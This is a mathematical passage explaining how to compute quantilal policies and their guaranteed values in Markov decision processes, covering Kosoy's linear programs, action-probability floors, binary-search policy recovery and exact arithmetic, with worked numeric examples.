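The payoff must also be linear in the controller's choice, and the products of action probabilities seem to prevent this. Kosoy avoids them by letting the controller draw a complete deterministic policy at random before the process starts. Any randomised policy is equivalent to such a draw, as if the agent had tossed all its coins in advance. The expected payoff is then the average payoff of the deterministic policies, weighted by the probability of drawing each, and this average is linear in those probabilities. The payoff is also linear in the penalties, so Sion's theorem applies and

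QV = lowest value, over all P within the budget, of the best reward that an ordinary MDP with rewards R − ηP allows.

### The linear program

For a fixed P, let V(s) be the most that the controller can earn when the process starts in s. These values satisfy the Bellman equation

V(s) = (1 − λ) × [R(s) − ηP(s)] + λ × (highest value, over actions a, of Σ T(t|s,a) × V(t)),

where T(t|s,a) is the probability that state t follows state s and action a, and the sum runs over all states t. The factor 1 − λ is the weight of the current step.

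The maximum over actions is not linear, but a set of inequalities can replace it. For every state s and every action a, require

V(s) ≥ (1 − λ) × [R(s) − ηP(s)] + λ × Σ T(t|s,a) × V(t).

Any numbers V that satisfy all these inequalities are at least as high as the true values. Whatever the controller does first, V(s) is at least the payoff of the current step plus λ times the average of V over the possible next states. Applying the inequality n times shows that V(s) is at least the payoff from the first n steps plus a remainder that is multiplied by λⁿ and so vanishes as n grows. The true values also satisfy the inequalities, so minimising the starting value gives what the best policy earns. This is the standard linear program for an ordinary MDP, which *Efficiently Solving Discounted MDPs with Predictions on Transition Matrices* (2025) credits to Martin Puterman's textbook.

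Kosoy's Proposition A.3 goes one step further and treats the penalties as unknowns too. Each P(s) appears in the inequalities multiplied only by known numbers, so the problem remains linear. The adversary can therefore choose P while the program calculates the controller's best reply. The full program is to minimise the average of V(s) over the starting distribution, subject to

- V(s) − λ × Σ T(t|s,a) × V(t) + η(1 − λ) × P(s) ≥ (1 − λ) × R(s), for every state s and action a
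- P(s) ≥ 0, for every state s
- Σ Zσ(s) × P(s) ≤ 1

and the minimum is QV. The program grows slowly with the size of the MDP:

| Part of the program | How many | With 50 states and 2 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown values V(s) | one per state | 50 |
| Unknown penalties P(s) | one per state | 50 |
| Bellman inequalities | one per state and action | 100 |
| Penalties at least zero | one per state | 50 |
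| Budget | one | 1 |

Penalties outside the budget have no upper limit, but this causes no difficulty. Suppose the worked example had a fourth destination, with a reward of 100, that the reference never visits. With η = 0.5, a penalty of 194 reduces its value to 3, less than the 10/3 that the best other destinations are worth in equilibrium. The controller would avoid it, and increasing the penalty further would have no effect.

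The approach requires that the adversary change only the rewards, not the transition probabilities. If the adversary could choose those probabilities, the inequalities would contain products of unknown probabilities and unknown values, and the program would no longer be linear. Gadot and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard when the set of possible transitions is arbitrary.

### Running time

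Kosoy states in the first part of Proposition 5 that an algorithm can compute QV in polynomial time if the rewards, the transition probabilities, the starting distribution, λ, η and the reference's visit shares are all rational numbers. Writing down the linear program takes work roughly proportional to the total length of these inputs, and a general polynomial-time method for linear programs then solves it. Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity*, trace the first such methods to Leonid Khachiyan in 1979 and Narendra Karmarkar in 1984.

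The length of the input includes the digits of each number. It is still an open question whether some algorithm can solve every linear program in a number of arithmetic operations that is bounded by a polynomial in the number of unknowns and constraints, however many digits the numbers have. Dadush and colleagues call such an algorithm strongly polynomial. Ordinary discounted MDPs come close to having one. With n states and m actions, according to *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes* (2012), the simplex method with a suitable rule for choosing its steps runs in time of order

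nm/(1 − λ) × log(n/(1 − λ)).

The simplex bound is polynomial for any fixed discount factor λ but grows without limit as λ approaches 1. For λ = 0.999999, the factor 1/(1 − λ) is a million, although λ has only six decimal places. General polynomial-time methods avoid this growth because their running time depends on the number of digits in λ. The simplex bound also applies specifically to the ordinary program. It does not automatically carry over to Kosoy's program, which has additional unknowns and a budget that links all the states.

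### Solving the example from the adversary's side

In the worked example, the agent never leaves A, B or C, so the Bellman inequalities for these states reduce to V(A) = 2 − 0.5P(A), V(B) = 6 − 0.5P(B) and V(C) = 10 − 0.5P(C). The agent spends half of its discounted time in the start state and half in its destination, so the adversary has to minimise

−0.25 × P(start) + 0.5 × (highest of V(A), V(B) and V(C))

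with the budget 0.5P(start) + 0.35P(A) + 0.125P(B) + 0.025P(C) ≤ 1.

The controller picks the best destination, so the adversary should start with C. Lowering C from 10 to 6, level with B, takes a penalty of 8 and uses 0.2 of the budget. After that, penalising C alone achieves nothing, because the controller would switch to B. Lowering both by 1 takes an extra penalty of 2 on each and uses 0.3 of the budget. The remaining 0.8 therefore lowers them by 8/3, to 10/3. The total penalties are then the equilibrium ones, 16/3 on B and 40/3 on C. The budget runs out before B and C fall to A's level of 2, so A needs no penalty.

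Putting the whole budget on the start state would reduce the controller's payoff only from 5 to 4.5, and so would spreading it evenly, with a penalty of 1 on every state. The penalties on B and C reduce the payoff to 5/3.

Any penalty within the budget gives an upper limit on QV, and any policy's guarantee gives a lower limit. Here both limits are 5/3, so QV is exactly 5/3. The same check works for an MDP of any size, without trusting the software that produced the solution.

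The program gives QV and the adversary's optimal penalty, but these don't determine which policy to use. Against that penalty, "always b", "always c" and every mixture of the two earn 5/3, so all of them are best replies, even though "always b" and "always c" guarantee much less. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) later obtained the right mixture directly from a different program, whose unknowns are visit shares.

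### How the value depends on the penalty weight

Repeating the calculation for other penalty weights shows how the adversary's strategy changes:

| η | Penalty on A | Penalty on B | Penalty on C | Worth of the best destination | QV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 4.44 | 17.78 | 4.67 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5.33 | 13.33 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 4.6 | 8.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

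When η is small, even the largest possible penalty on C leaves it better than B, so the adversary spends everything there. As η grows, the same budget does more damage. The adversary first has enough to bring C down to B, and eventually enough to bring both down to A and then lower all three together. The value is

- 5 − 20η for η up to 0.1
- (10/3) × (1 − η) for η between 0.1 and 0.7
- 1.7 − η for η above 0.7

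and the formulas agree where the ranges meet, with QV = 3 at η = 0.1 and QV = 1 at η = 0.7.

For any fixed policy, the stated reward minus η times the maximum ratio is a straight line in η. QV is the highest of these lines at each η, so its slope is minus the maximum ratio of the policy that is quantilal there. The slopes of −20, −10/3 and −1 belong to "always c", the mixture of b and c, and the reference, respectively. A designer can therefore estimate the maximum ratio from QV at two nearby values of η, without knowing the policy. It also follows that QV never rises with η and that its slope becomes less steep as η grows.

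### How the value depends on the other parameters

According to Kosoy's Proposition 4, QV is a continuous function of all its inputs, which are λ, η, the transition probabilities, the rewards, the starting distribution and the reference's visit shares. It has finitely many pieces, each a rational function (one polynomial divided by another).

This follows from the linear program, which has 2|S| unknowns for |S| states and reaches its minimum at a corner where 2|S| of the constraints hold with equality. Solving these linear equations gives V and P, and therefore QV, as ratios of polynomials in the inputs. Changing an input may move the minimum to a corner defined by a different set of constraints, which starts a new piece. There are finitely many ways to choose 2|S| constraints, so the number of pieces is finite.

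For an ordinary MDP, the same conclusion has a simpler explanation. There are finitely many deterministic policies, the value of each is a rational function of λ, and the optimal value is the highest of these values. One deterministic policy, called a Blackwell policy, remains optimal for all λ close enough to 1. Quantilal policies lack this stability, and their action probabilities may change continuously with λ.

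For example, an agent at a junction can go straight to room B, straight to room C, or into a corridor that leads to C one step later. Once it enters a room, it stays there. It earns a reward of 1 while in either room and nothing elsewhere. The reference policy chooses B or the corridor with equal probability, and η is 0.3. The controller may go straight to C even though the reference policy never does, because a penalty on C is the same for both routes.

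The reference's visit shares are λ/2 for B and λ²/2 for C, which it reaches a step later. A controller that goes straight to B with probability x, and otherwise straight to C, has shares of λx and λ(1 − x). Its ratios to the reference are 2x and 2(1 − x)/λ. The maximum ratio is lowest when these are equal, at x = 1/(1 + λ), which gives a guarantee of λ − 0.6/(1 + λ). This is QV for λ above about 0.42. For lower λ, the gain from reaching C sooner does not make up for the higher ratio, so the reference itself is quantilal and QV is λ(1 + λ)/2 − 0.3.

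| λ | Probability of going to B | QV |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.100 |
| 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.584 |
| 0.99 | 0.503 | 0.688 |
| 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.699 |

The probability of choosing B keeps changing as λ approaches 1, but QV approaches 0.7. Kosoy's Corollary 1 shows that QV always converges if the reference policy is stationary and stays the same while λ changes. The reference policy's visit shares are then rational functions of λ. Because there are only finitely many pieces, a single rational function must describe QV for all λ close enough to 1. That function could fail to converge only by growing without limit near λ = 1, which is impossible because QV always lies between the lowest reward minus η and the highest reward.

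The corollary also means that a designer can approximate QV for a very patient agent with a Taylor series around λ = 1. In the two-room example, the first two terms are 0.7 − 1.15 × (1 − λ). At λ = 0.99 they give 0.6885, which matches the exact value to four decimal places.

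## Imposing minimum action probabilities and comparing the values

The value program gives QV but not a policy that attains it. Kosoy finds one by repeatedly checking whether the guaranteed value would fall if the agent had to take a given action in a given state with at least some minimum probability, or floor. The value stays the same exactly when some quantilal policy takes the action at least that often. A binary search over the floors then converges on a policy. Each step requires the guaranteed value under a given set of floors, which Kosoy computes in the proof of Proposition 5 by building the floors into the environment and running the value program again.

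### Building the floors into the environment

In each state s, the floors β define a lottery over the actions and a blank outcome ⊥. The environment runs this lottery before the agent acts. With probability β(a|s), the outcome is action a and the agent must take it. With the remaining probability, β(⊥|s), the outcome is blank and the controller chooses the action freely. The floors in a state can add up to at most 1, and if they add up to exactly 1, the controller has no choice in that state.

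For the controller, this is an ordinary MDP with different transition probabilities. If it chooses a in state s, the next state is t with probability

Tβ(t|s,a) = β(⊥|s) × T(t|s,a) + Σ β(b|s) × T(t|s,b),

where the sum runs over all actions b. The rewards stay as they were, because they depend only on the state.

Suppose the controller follows a policy π in this modified MDP. Averaging Tβ over its choices gives the probability of moving from s to t:

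Σ [β(a|s) + β(⊥|s) × π(a|s)] × T(t|s,a), summed over all actions a.

An agent in the original MDP would move in exactly the same way if it took each action with the probability in square brackets. The effective policy is therefore

π′(a|s) = β(a|s) + β(⊥|s) × π(a|s),

and it takes every action at least as often as the floor requires.

Conversely, the controller can produce any policy π′ that respects the floors by taking action a with probability [π′(a|s) − β(a|s)] / β(⊥|s) on a blank draw. These probabilities are nonnegative and sum to 1. Where β(⊥|s) is zero, π′ must equal β and the controller's choice makes no difference. The modified MDP therefore allows exactly the visit distributions that floor-respecting policies produce in the original MDP.

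Take the worked example, where actions a, b and c lead from the start state to A, B and C, and put a floor of 0.1 on a. The transition probabilities from the start state become:

| Controller's choice | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| c | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

If the controller chooses b with probability 5/6 and c with probability 1/6, the agent takes a, b and c with probabilities 0.1, 0.75 and 0.15.

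A special case of this construction is standard in reinforcement learning. An agent that is still learning often tries a random action with some small probability ε, which gives each of n actions a minimum probability of ε/n. *Monte Carlo Methods*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, moves this requirement into the environment, which with probability ε replaces the chosen action with a random one. The best value in this new environment equals the best value in the original one among policies that meet the minimums. The chapter uses this to prove that step-by-step policy improvement stops only at the best such policy. Kosoy's version allows a different minimum for each action in each state.

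### Why floors cannot raise the value

The constrained value, QVβ, is the highest guarantee available in the modified MDP:

QVβ = highest value, over all policies π, of Σ Zβπ(s) × R(s) − η × (largest ratio of Zβπ(s) to Zσ(s)),

where Zβπ is the visit distribution of π in the modified MDP. QVβ is never higher than QV. Every visit distribution that the controller can produce under the floors is also available without them. The adversary's options don't change, since its budget still depends on Zσ. Each policy therefore has the same guarantee as before, and the controller has fewer policies to choose from. For the same reason, raising a floor further can never increase the value.

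The proof depends on keeping the reference distribution unchanged. Suppose we set a minimum probability of 0.5 for c in the worked example and mistakenly imposed it on the reference policy as well. The reference would then take c with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525 instead of 0.05. Always choosing c would have a maximum ratio of 1.90 and would seem to guarantee 4.05, far above the QV of 5/3. But imposing the minimum changes neither the trusted behaviour nor the harm that may be hidden in C. With the original reference, always choosing c guarantees −5, and the correct constrained value is −1.

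The original Zσ may be impossible to achieve in the modified MDP. For example, no policy with a floor of 0.5 on c visits C as rarely as the reference does. The value program still computes QVβ once Tβ replaces T, because Kosoy's Proposition A.3 holds for a budget based on any distribution over states, even one that no policy produces. If the floors are rational, so are the new transition probabilities, and the running time remains polynomial.

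### The equality test

QVβ equals QV exactly when some quantilal policy respects every floor.

First suppose that such a policy exists. The formula for blank draws converts it into a policy for the modified MDP that has the same visit distribution and therefore the same guarantee, QV. So QVβ is at least QV. Since QVβ cannot be higher than QV, the two are equal.

Suppose the two values are equal. The modified MDP is a finite MDP with geometric discounting, so Kosoy's results on existence and stationarity apply to it, and some stationary policy attains QVβ. The corresponding effective policy is also stationary, respects the floors, and has the same guarantee in the original MDP. Since QVβ equals QV, the effective policy is quantilal. This step needs a policy that attains QVβ exactly, because if policies could only approach QVβ, equal values would not show that any quantilal policy respects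 the floors.

There may be many quantilal policies, and the test checks whether at least one of them respects the floor. In the worked example with η = 0.1, always choosing c guarantees 3, and so does any mixture of b and c that gives b a probability of at most 5/6. A floor of 0.5 on b therefore passes the test, and so does a floor of 0.9 on c, but no policy can respect both. Finding a single policy that respects several floors requires testing them together.

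Floors in states that the agent never reaches always pass, since the action probabilities there affect neither the reward nor the maximum ratio.

The comparison has to be exact. In the worked example, a floor of one in a billion on action a lowers the value by two-thirds of a billionth, which software that rounds its results could easily miss. Polynomial-time methods for linear programs with rational inputs can return both values as exact fractions.

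### What floors cost in the worked example

The quantilal policy for η = 0.5 never takes a, so any floor on a has a cost. Let the floor be x. The controller does best to take a with probability x and split the rest between b and c in the old proportions of five to one. The stated reward is then x + (10/3)(1 − x), and the maximum ratio is (10/3)(1 − x). Subtracting half of the ratio gives

QVβ = x + (5/3)(1 − x) = 5/3 − 2x/3, for x up to 0.7.

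A floor of 0.1 lowers the value to 1.6. At 0.7, the best remaining policy is the reference itself, and the value is 1.2.

The slope of −2/3 can also be derived from the adversary's penalties. The best penalties are the same as without the floor, and they leave A worth 2 and B and C worth 10/3 each. The agent spends half of its discounted time in A, B or C, so each unit of probability that the floor moves to action a lowers the value by half of 10/3 − 2, which is 2/3. When the floor is above 0.7, the agent visits A disproportionately often and the adversary starts to penalise A as well. The value then falls faster, reaching 0.29 when the agent must always take a.

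Imposing a minimum probability on b does not lower the value until the minimum exceeds 5/6, the probability that the quantilal policy already gives b. Above 5/6, b has the highest ratio and the adversary moves its whole budget to B. A minimum of y then gives a value of 5 − 4y, which is 1.5 when y = 0.875. A minimum probability on c lowers the value once it exceeds 1/6. The adversary then puts its whole budget on C, and a minimum of z gives a value of 3 − 8z.

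| Floor | Best effective policy (a, b, c) | Stated reward | Maximum ratio | QVβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0.833, 0.167 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 0.1 on a | 0.1, 0.75, 0.15 | 3.10 | 3.00 | 1.60 |
| 0.7 on a | 0.7, 0.25, 0.05 | 1.70 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.8 on b | 0, 0.833, 0.167 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 0.875 on b | 0, 0.875, 0.125 | 3.25 | 3.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.2 on c | 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 3.40 | 4.00 | 1.40 |
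| 0.5 on c | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 4.00 | 10.00 | −1.00 |

Imposing a minimum probability on action a makes the agent more cautious than it needs to be. Imposing one on action c raises the stated reward but raises the worst-case penalty by more. Once the minimum for c exceeds 0.225, the agent would do better to imitate the reference policy, but the constraint prevents this.

Imposing two floors together can lower the value by more than the sum of their separate reductions. A floor of 5/6 on b alone doesn't lower the value, and a floor of 0.1 on a alone lowers it by 0.07, but imposing both lowers it by 0.4. Under the floor on a alone, the controller takes the required probability from b and c in proportion. When the floor on b also applies, all of it has to come from c, which has the highest reward.

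Researchers sometimes accept such a loss deliberately. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Li, Mintz and colleagues, 2025) studies health trials in which an app repeatedly decides whether to send each participant a prompt, such as a reminder to move. An algorithm that only looks for the best choice may stop sending a prompt early, leaving too little data to measure its effect across all participants. The paper therefore sets a minimum and a maximum probability for each option. On data from two trials, one on physical activity and one on bipolar disorder, this kept enough variation to detect treatment effects without significantly increasing the reward lost. In multiplayer games, minimum probabilities can also represent occasional mistakes.

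### Floors as linear constraints

Floors can also enter the calculation without any change to the environment. Let φ(s,a) be the share of discounted time in which the agent is in state s and takes action a. The total share of s is Σ φ(s,b), summed over all actions b, and the probability of a in s is φ(s,a) divided by this total. The floor π(a|s) ≥ β(a|s) therefore becomes

φ(s,a) ≥ β(a|s) × Σ φ(s,b).

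With β fixed, both sides are linear in φ. Kosoy's later program, which has these shares as its unknowns, can therefore include the floors as extra constraints, at most one per state and action. With these constraints, its maximum is QVβ. If β were also unknown, the right-hand side would contain products of unknowns, and the program would no longer be linear.

When a state's total share is zero, the constraint reduces to 0 ≥ 0, so Kosoy's method allows any action probabilities there. A designer who wants the minimum probabilities to hold in every state has to choose probabilities in these states that meet the minimums.

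In the worked example, the start state has a total share of 0.5, so a floor of 0.1 on a requires φ(start,a) ≥ 0.05. The best shares for a, b and c are 0.05, 0.375 and 0.075. Dividing these by 0.5 gives 0.1, 0.75 and 0.15, the same probabilities found earlier.

*A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2024) uses the same form for lower and upper limits on action probabilities, and treats limits on state visits as a separate kind of constraint. The difference matters if a designer wants an action to happen a certain amount overall. Suppose a warehouse robot must inspect a fire door in at least 10% of the steps it spends in a corridor. It can satisfy this minimum by avoiding the corridor and never inspecting the door. Requiring φ(corridor, inspect) to be at least 0.01 would rule this out, but may be impossible to meet if the corridor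 is hard to reach.

Their training method enforces constraints by adjusting the reward, which gives another way to see how much a floor lowers the value. In the worked example, suppose the agent's reward increases by 4/3 whenever it takes action a in the start state and decreases by 4x/3 for every step spent there. If the agent takes a with probability x, these adjustments cancel on average. Under the adversary's best penalties, the added reward makes a worth as much as b and c, so the controller has no reason to avoid it. All three actions are then worth 10/3 − 4x/3, and half of this is the constrained value, 5/3 − 2x/3.

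The size of the bonus can help a designer decide whether to impose a floor. Suppose A has a benefit of h that the stated reward leaves out. A floor of 0.1 on a secures 0.05h and lowers the original guarantee by 0.067, so it is worthwhile if h is greater than 4/3.

### Floors and caps

A quantilizer caps each action's probability at 1/q times its reference probability. This limits how often the agent can take any risky action without requiring any particular action, but a minimum probability may require an action that the reference policy takes rarely or never.

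The worst case is an action that can lead to a state the reference never visits. If the agent can reach the state where the floor applies, even a floor of one in a billion makes QVβ minus infinity, since no policy that may enter a state the reference never visits has a guarantee. The same problem affects random exploration. With ε = 0.1, exploring evenly among the three actions of the worked example lowers the value by only 0.02, but adding a fourth action that leads to a state the reference never visits removes the guarantee.

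Moderate floors can also compound over a sequence of decisions. In the six-door example, the reference opens each door with probability 0.1, so a floor of 0.5 is only five times the reference probability. But an agent that respects all six floors reaches the last room with probability at least 1/64, which is 15,625 times the reference probability, and the worst-case weighted penalty is at least 15,625η.

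Floors no higher than the reference policy's action probabilities are much safer, because the reference policy satisfies them and QVβ therefore can't fall below the guarantee from imitation. One simple choice is to set each floor to a fraction θ of the reference probability. At each step, the agent then follows the reference policy with probability θ and the controller chooses the action with probability 1 − θ. In the worked example, the value falls linearly from 5/3 at θ = 0 to 1.2 at θ = 1.

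Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, compare a method that uses both floors and caps with one that uses only caps. Their agent learns from a fixed set of records of a baseline policy's behaviour and cannot try actions itself. The danger is a poor estimate of an action's effects rather than a hidden penalty. If an action appears too rarely in the records for a given state, the first method copies the baseline's probability for it exactly, and the agent may redistribute only the remaining probability among actions with enough data. In Kosoy's terms, each uncertain action has a floor equal to its baseline probability, and the controller may not choose it on a blank draw. Laroche and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the resulting policy is at most slightly worse than the baseline.

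Their second method keeps only the cap, so the agent may take an uncertain action less often than the baseline, or never. The proof no longer applies, since the agent may drop a good action because of a misleading estimate. But in experiments that repeated the whole procedure 100,000 times in each environment, the second method was even safer than the first and earned more in most cases. Laroche and colleagues suggest that the floor may still be useful when the agent will collect more data and learn again, because it keeps the agent trying the actions it knows least about.

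## Recovering the policy by binary search or by one linear program

QV and the adversary's optimal penalty don't determine a policy that guarantees QV, because a best reply to that penalty may guarantee much less. Kosoy finds such a policy by repeating the equality test from the proof of Proposition 5. The test works because a floor leaves the guaranteed value unchanged exactly when some quantilal policy satisfies it.

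### The binary search

The search handles one pair of state and action at a time:

1. Compute QV and set every floor to zero.
2. Choose a pair. Its highest acceptable floor lies between 0 and the probability that the other floors in the same state leave free.
3. Set the floor to the midpoint of this interval and compute QVβ. If QVβ equals QV, keep the upper half of the interval, and otherwise keep the lower half.
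4. After a fixed number of halvings, fix the floor at the lower end of the interval. Go on to the next pair with all earlier floors still in force.

Halving works because raising a floor never raises the value, so the acceptable floors form an interval that starts at 0. In the worked example, the search on action b begins as follows:

| Floor tested on b | QVβ | Result | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
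| 0.5 | 5/3 | accepted | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 5/3 | accepted | 0.75 to 1 |
| 0.875 | 1.5 | rejected | 0.75 to 0.875 |
| 0.8125 | 5/3 | accepted | 0.8125 to 0.875 |
| 0.84375 | 1.625 | rejected | 0.8125 to 0.84375 |
| 0.828125 | 5/3 | accepted | 0.828125 to 0.84375 |

The interval narrows toward 5/6, the probability that the quantilal policy assigns to b, but never reaches it. Writing 1 for each acceptance and 0 for each rejection gives the binary digits of 5/6, which go on forever.

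Suppose the search stops after four halvings and fixes the floor on b at 0.8125. That leaves 0.1875 for c. The search accepts floors of 0.09375, 0.140625 and 0.1640625 and rejects 0.17578125, which is above 1/6. It then rejects every floor it tries on a. The final floors add up to about 0.977, so about 0.023 of the probability in the start state remains unassigned.

The earlier floors must stay in force because two floors that each pass alone can fail together. The search order therefore determines which policy is found when there are several quantilal policies. With a penalty weight of 0.1, starting with b or with c leads to a policy that guarantees 3. Starting with b gives the same mixture as before, whose stated reward and maximum ratio are both 3.33. Starting with c gives the policy that always chooses c, with a stated reward of 5 and a maximum ratio of 20.

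### Where the error comes from

The policy still needs a rule for distributing the unassigned probability, and a careless rule can lower the guarantee considerably. After four halvings in the worked example, sharing this probability between b and c in proportion to their floors gives them probabilities of 0.832 and 0.168. The resulting guarantee is 1.656, close to the QV of 1.667. Giving all of it to a lowers the guarantee to 1.641, and giving all of it to c lowers it to 1.5. If a fourth action led to a state the reference never visits, giving that action any of the unassigned probability would leave the policy with no guarantee.

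Sharing in proportion avoids this last danger. Some quantilal policy respects all the final floors, so in each state it reaches, it gives positive probability to every action that has a positive floor. An agent that uses only those actions cannot enter a state that this policy avoids.

With m actions and k halvings per pair, the remainder is at most m/2ᵏ in each state. Some quantilal policy respects all the final floors, and it can't give any action a probability more than 1/2ᵏ above its floor, because it would then also respect a higher floor that the search rejected.

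Kosoy's proof describes the search in a single sentence and doesn't calculate how much the remainder can cost, but a bound is easy to derive. Let δ be the largest remainder in any state. The recovered policy and the quantilal policy agree on all but δ of the probability, so one can run them side by side in such a way that they choose different actions with probability at most δ at each step. They have separated by step n with probability at most nδ. Averaged over the discount weights, this is δλ/(1 − λ), and no state's visit share can differ between the policies by more than that. The loss in the guarantee is therefore at most

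δ × λ/(1 − λ) × [highest reward − lowest reward + η/z],

where z is the reference's smallest positive visit share. The term η/z is there because a small increase in visits to a rare state can raise the maximum ratio a lot. In the worked example, the bound after four halvings is 0.70, far above the actual loss of 0.011. A designer doesn't have to rely on the bound, because the guarantee of any finished policy follows directly from its visit shares.

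If the loss is at most ε, the recovered policy and the adversary's optimal penalty form an ε-equilibrium. The recovered policy earns at least QV − ε against every penalty in the budget, and no policy earns more than QV against the optimal penalty. When the two are played against each other, the payoff is therefore between QV − ε and QV, so neither player can gain more than ε by changing its strategy.

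Each further halving cuts the possible remainder in half, so reducing the error a thousandfold takes about ten more halvings per pair. The running time in Proposition 5 therefore grows with ln(1/ε) rather than 1/ε. The factors 1/(1 − λ) and 1/z also enter only through their logarithms, which are at most proportional to the number of digits in the inputs.

### Counting the work

An MDP with 100 states and 5 actions has 500 state-action pairs. At 20 halvings per pair, the binary search requires 10,000 linear programs, plus one for QV. If each program takes a tenth of a second, the search takes about 17 minutes.

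Twenty halvings leave at most five millionths of the probability in any state unassigned, but that may not be accurate enough. Suppose λ is 0.99, the rewards span 10, the penalty weight is 0.5 and the reference policy is in its rarest state a millionth of the time. By the bound above, bringing the loss below 0.01 then takes 35 halvings per pair, or 17,500 linear programs in total.

### Why the test needs exact arithmetic

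Ordinary software rounds numbers to about 16 significant digits, which can make two equal values look different. The search never returns to a half it has discarded, so one false rejection can lead to a worse policy. Suppose rounding makes the search reject the floor of 0.5 on b. The search then fixes b just below 0.5 and c just below 1/6, leaving a third of the probability unassigned. Dividing this third between b and c in proportion gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. This policy guarantees only 1.00, whereas imitating the reference guarantees 1.20.

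A tolerance only partly solves the rounding problem. If the search accepts any QVβ within τ of QV, it can raise the floor on b to 5/6 + τ/4, which is a minor error. But raising the floor that far uses almost all of the tolerance, so the later tests on c fall very close to the threshold, where rounding can again decide the result.

Software for analysing MDPs does make such mistakes. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) describes a small MDP in which the probability of reaching a goal state exceeds one half. The program Prism, in its default configuration, reported that the probability was at most one half. Prism and another program, Storm, gave the right answer only when they used exact fractions, although Storm had an algorithm that would have been reliable without rounding. The example contains a probability of one in a million, but longer chains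 of ordinary probabilities cause the same error.

In principle, calculating with more digits would settle the test, because two different fractions with denominators of at most H differ by at least 1/H². Gleixner and Steffy (2019), in *Linear Programming using Limited-Precision Oracles*, give a formula for such an H for any linear program with rational inputs. They also show that worst-case accuracy requirements of this kind can far exceed what a problem needs. For a program with six unknowns and three constraints, a standard theorem on converting approximate solutions to exact ones requires an accuracy of about 10^−169,059. But the coordinates of that program's corners have denominators of at most 8, so an error below 1/128 in each unknown would be small enough to recover the exact fractions.

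### The single linear program

In April 2018 Kosoy replaced the search with one linear program that produces an exact quantilal policy. Its unknowns are QV and φ(s,a), the share of discounted time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. Let ξ(s) be the total share of state s, which is Σ φ(s,b) summed over all actions b. The program maximises QV subject to

- φ(s,a) ≥ 0 for every state s and action a, and all the shares add up to 1
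- ξ(t) − λ × Σ φ(s,a) × T(t|s,a) = (1 − λ) × Pr(start in t), for every state t, where the sum runs over all states s and actions a
- φ(s,a) = 0 for every action a, if the reference never visits s
- QV ≤ Σ R(t) × ξ(t) − (η/Zσ(s)) × ξ(s), for every state s that the reference visits, where the sum runs over all states t.

The equations in the second line are flow constraints, which require the share of time spent in each state to equal the share from starting there plus the share from transitions into it. Adding them up shows that the time shares of all states total 1, so the separate condition requiring this is redundant.

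Each inequality in the last line gives the controller's payoff when the adversary puts its whole budget on one state s. No other penalty lowers the payoff more than the worst of these, so the largest QV that satisfies all the inequalities is the stated reward minus η times the maximum ratio.

The payoff is linear in the shares φ but not in the action probabilities, which are computed at the end by division.

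### Why dividing the shares gives the policy

Suppose φ satisfies the constraints. In every state with ξ(s) > 0, let the policy take action a with probability π(a|s) = φ(s,a)/ξ(s). These probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1. In states with ξ(s) = 0, the policy can use any action probabilities. In both cases, φ(s,a) = ξ(s) × π(a|s). Substituting this into the flow constraints gives the balance equation for the visit shares of π, with ξ in place of Zπ.

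That equation has only one solution. The difference between ξ and Zπ must equal λ times what it becomes after one step of the process. One step under a fixed policy cannot increase the sum of its absolute values, and multiplying by λ shrinks that sum, so the difference must be zero. The policy therefore has exactly the visit shares that the program calculated, whatever it would do in states with a share of zero.

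Conversely, for any stationary policy π, φ(s,a) = Zπ(s) × π(a|s) satisfies the flow constraints. The program therefore ranges over exactly the visit distributions that the controller can produce. Its maximum is the highest guarantee, so the policy obtained by division is quantilal.

A linear program with rational inputs and a finite maximum has a rational solution, and dividing one rational number by another gives a rational number. So, as Kosoy points out, there is always a quantilal policy whose probabilities are all rational. Polynomial-time algorithms can find the solution exactly, so the result no longer involves ε.

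### Solving the example

In the worked example, λ is 1/2 and no action leads back to the start state, so the flow constraint there requires φ(start,a) + φ(start,b) + φ(start,c) = 1/2. The constraints for the three destinations make the share of each one equal to the share of the action that leads to it. Write x, y and w for the shares of a, b and c. The stated reward is 2x + 6y + 10w, and the inequalities for B and C are

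- QV ≤ 2x + 6y + 10w − 4y
- QV ≤ 2x + 6y + 10w − 20w

because η/Zσ is 0.5/0.125 = 4 for B and 0.5/0.025 = 20 for C.

Adding two thirds of the inequality for B to one third of the inequality for C gives QV ≤ 2x + (10/3)(y + w). The three shares add up to 1/2, so QV is at most 5/3. Reaching 5/3 requires x = 0 and equality in both inequalities, so 4y = 20w. Since y + w = 1/2, this gives y = 5/12 and w = 1/12. Dividing by the start state's share of 1/2 gives b a probability of 5/6 and c a probability of 1/6. The inequalities for A and the start state hold strictly.

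The weights of two thirds and one third are the fractions of the adversary's budget that go to B and C in equilibrium. This is an example of linear programming duality. Every linear program has a dual, which has one unknown for each constraint of the original. If either program has an optimal solution, so does the other, and their optimal values are equal. The value program and the program for φ are duals, except that their shares differ in scale by a factor of 1 − λ.

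Common solution methods also calculate the dual unknowns, so software that computes QV can usually supply the policy too. In the worked example, the dual unknowns for the start state's three Bellman inequalities are 0, 5/6 and 1/6.

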